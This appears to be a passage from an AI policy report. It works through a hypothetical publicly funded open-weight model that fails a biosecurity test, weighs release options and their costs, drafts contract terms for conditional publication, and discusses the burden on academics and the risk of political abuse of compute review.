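
### A worked example

Suppose a European funder grants a company 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, worth about $29 million at the October 2026 transaction price, and the company promises to publish the weights. The company trains a model with 500 billion parameters, of which 45 billion are active, on 40 trillion tokens. The main run takes 6 × 4.5 × 10¹⁰ × 4 × 10¹³, or 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Experiments and post-training use the rest of the grant.

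Tests of the finished model then show that it can guide a novice through a difficult step in producing a dangerous virus, which no existing open-weight model can do. The company and the funder have several choices:

| Choice | Effect on the danger | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish as promised | permanent and uncontrolled | nothing to the company or funder |
| Train the model to refuse, then publish | users can undo it quickly | a few days |
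| Go back to an earlier copy | works if the ability appeared late in training | $2 million to repeat the last tenth of the run |
| Train again on filtered data | the best protection for published weights | $21 million and several months |
| Wait until an equal open model exists | avoids adding much risk | most of the model's advantage |
| Host the model | keeps safeguards and monitoring | $190,000 a year in chips per copy |

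Returning to an earlier copy is attractive if the ability came from scientific papers added near the end of the run. But the company would need the early tests to know that, and it has no compute left. A funder could prepare for this by holding back a tenth of the grant, enough to repeat the last tenth of the run with some to spare. If the ability was there from early on, hosting is probably the best choice while the team seeks money to train again.

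All of this assumes that the contract makes publication optional. If it requires publication, a company that responsibly withholds a dangerous model breaks its contract and may have to repay the grant. The funder could waive the clause, but it would have to decide in a hurry, under pressure from people who expected a free model, and with no agreed way to judge whether the model is too dangerous to release.

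A vague exception for "safety reasons" has the opposite problem. The company might earn more by keeping the model closed, and a worrying test result would give it an excuse. The time to settle this is before training, when neither side knows the result. A good clause would have at least these parts:

1. A short list of threats, with the test for each and the best open-weight model at the time as the baseline.
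2. An evaluator that neither the company nor the funder controls, with a deadline. If the evaluator misses it without good reason, the release goes ahead.
3. A duty to publish the weights if the model passes.
4. If it fails, hosted access for researchers and a new test every six months, since the marginal risk will fall as other open models improve.
5. Repayment of the grant's full rental value if the company sells exclusive access to a model it has not published.

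Some invented numbers show when such a clause is worth the trouble. Let a safe open model be worth $50 million to the public, let a dangerous one do $450 million of net harm, and let there be a 10% chance that the model turns out dangerous. If the company must publish regardless, the expected value is

0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 450 = $0

Now add tests that catch 80% of dangerous models but also wrongly block 5% of safe ones, and count a blocked model as worth nothing. The expected value becomes

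0.9 × 0.95 × 50 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 450 ≈ $34 million

If the chance of danger is only 1%, the tests raise the expected value by about $1 million, from $45 million to $46 million, and a thorough evaluation could cost that much. This supports light rules for models well behind the best open-weight ones and strict rules for those that might overtake them. Open weights were a condition of EUROPA's competition, so before the main run starts, the Commission should make sure its agreement with the consortium covers what happens if the model fails a test.

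### Academic burden and political control

Academics already spend a lot of time applying for compute, and safety forms would add to it, but under a tiered scheme most of them would have little to fill in. A grant of 50,000 H100-hours, large by the standards of EuroHPC's AI Factories, provides 1.4% of the compute at the 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP threshold suggested above. Perhaps a few European projects a year would exceed that threshold, and a team with millions of GPU-hours can spare someone to work with evaluators. There is a risk that officials will gradually extend the strict rules to everyone, because nobody blames them for adding questions.

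Political control is a more serious worry. A government that can withhold compute on safety grounds could use the same power against researchers whose work embarrasses it. The GovAI proposals suggested that hosts monitor for "the generation of large amounts of political content". The phrase referred to automated propaganda, but a government could easily apply that rule to its critics, or to academics who study propaganda.

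The American framework shows how this can go wrong even when the purpose is sensible. Axios found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a national security risk. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, notes that developers can do little to challenge a decision based on classified evidence. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the tests, but none to hide how the programme works.

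His distinction is also a good guide for a funder, which can keep the questions in a biological weapons test secret and still publish the list of threats, the thresholds, the evaluator's name and the number of projects it has refused. Limiting the list to a few severe physical and cyber harms would keep political speech off it, and a right of appeal to scientists outside the government would make abuse harder to hide.

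Defenders of review can also argue that it applies only to people who accept public money. That argument is fair for a company like Domyn, but a refusal may end the project for most universities, so universities most need the right of appeal.
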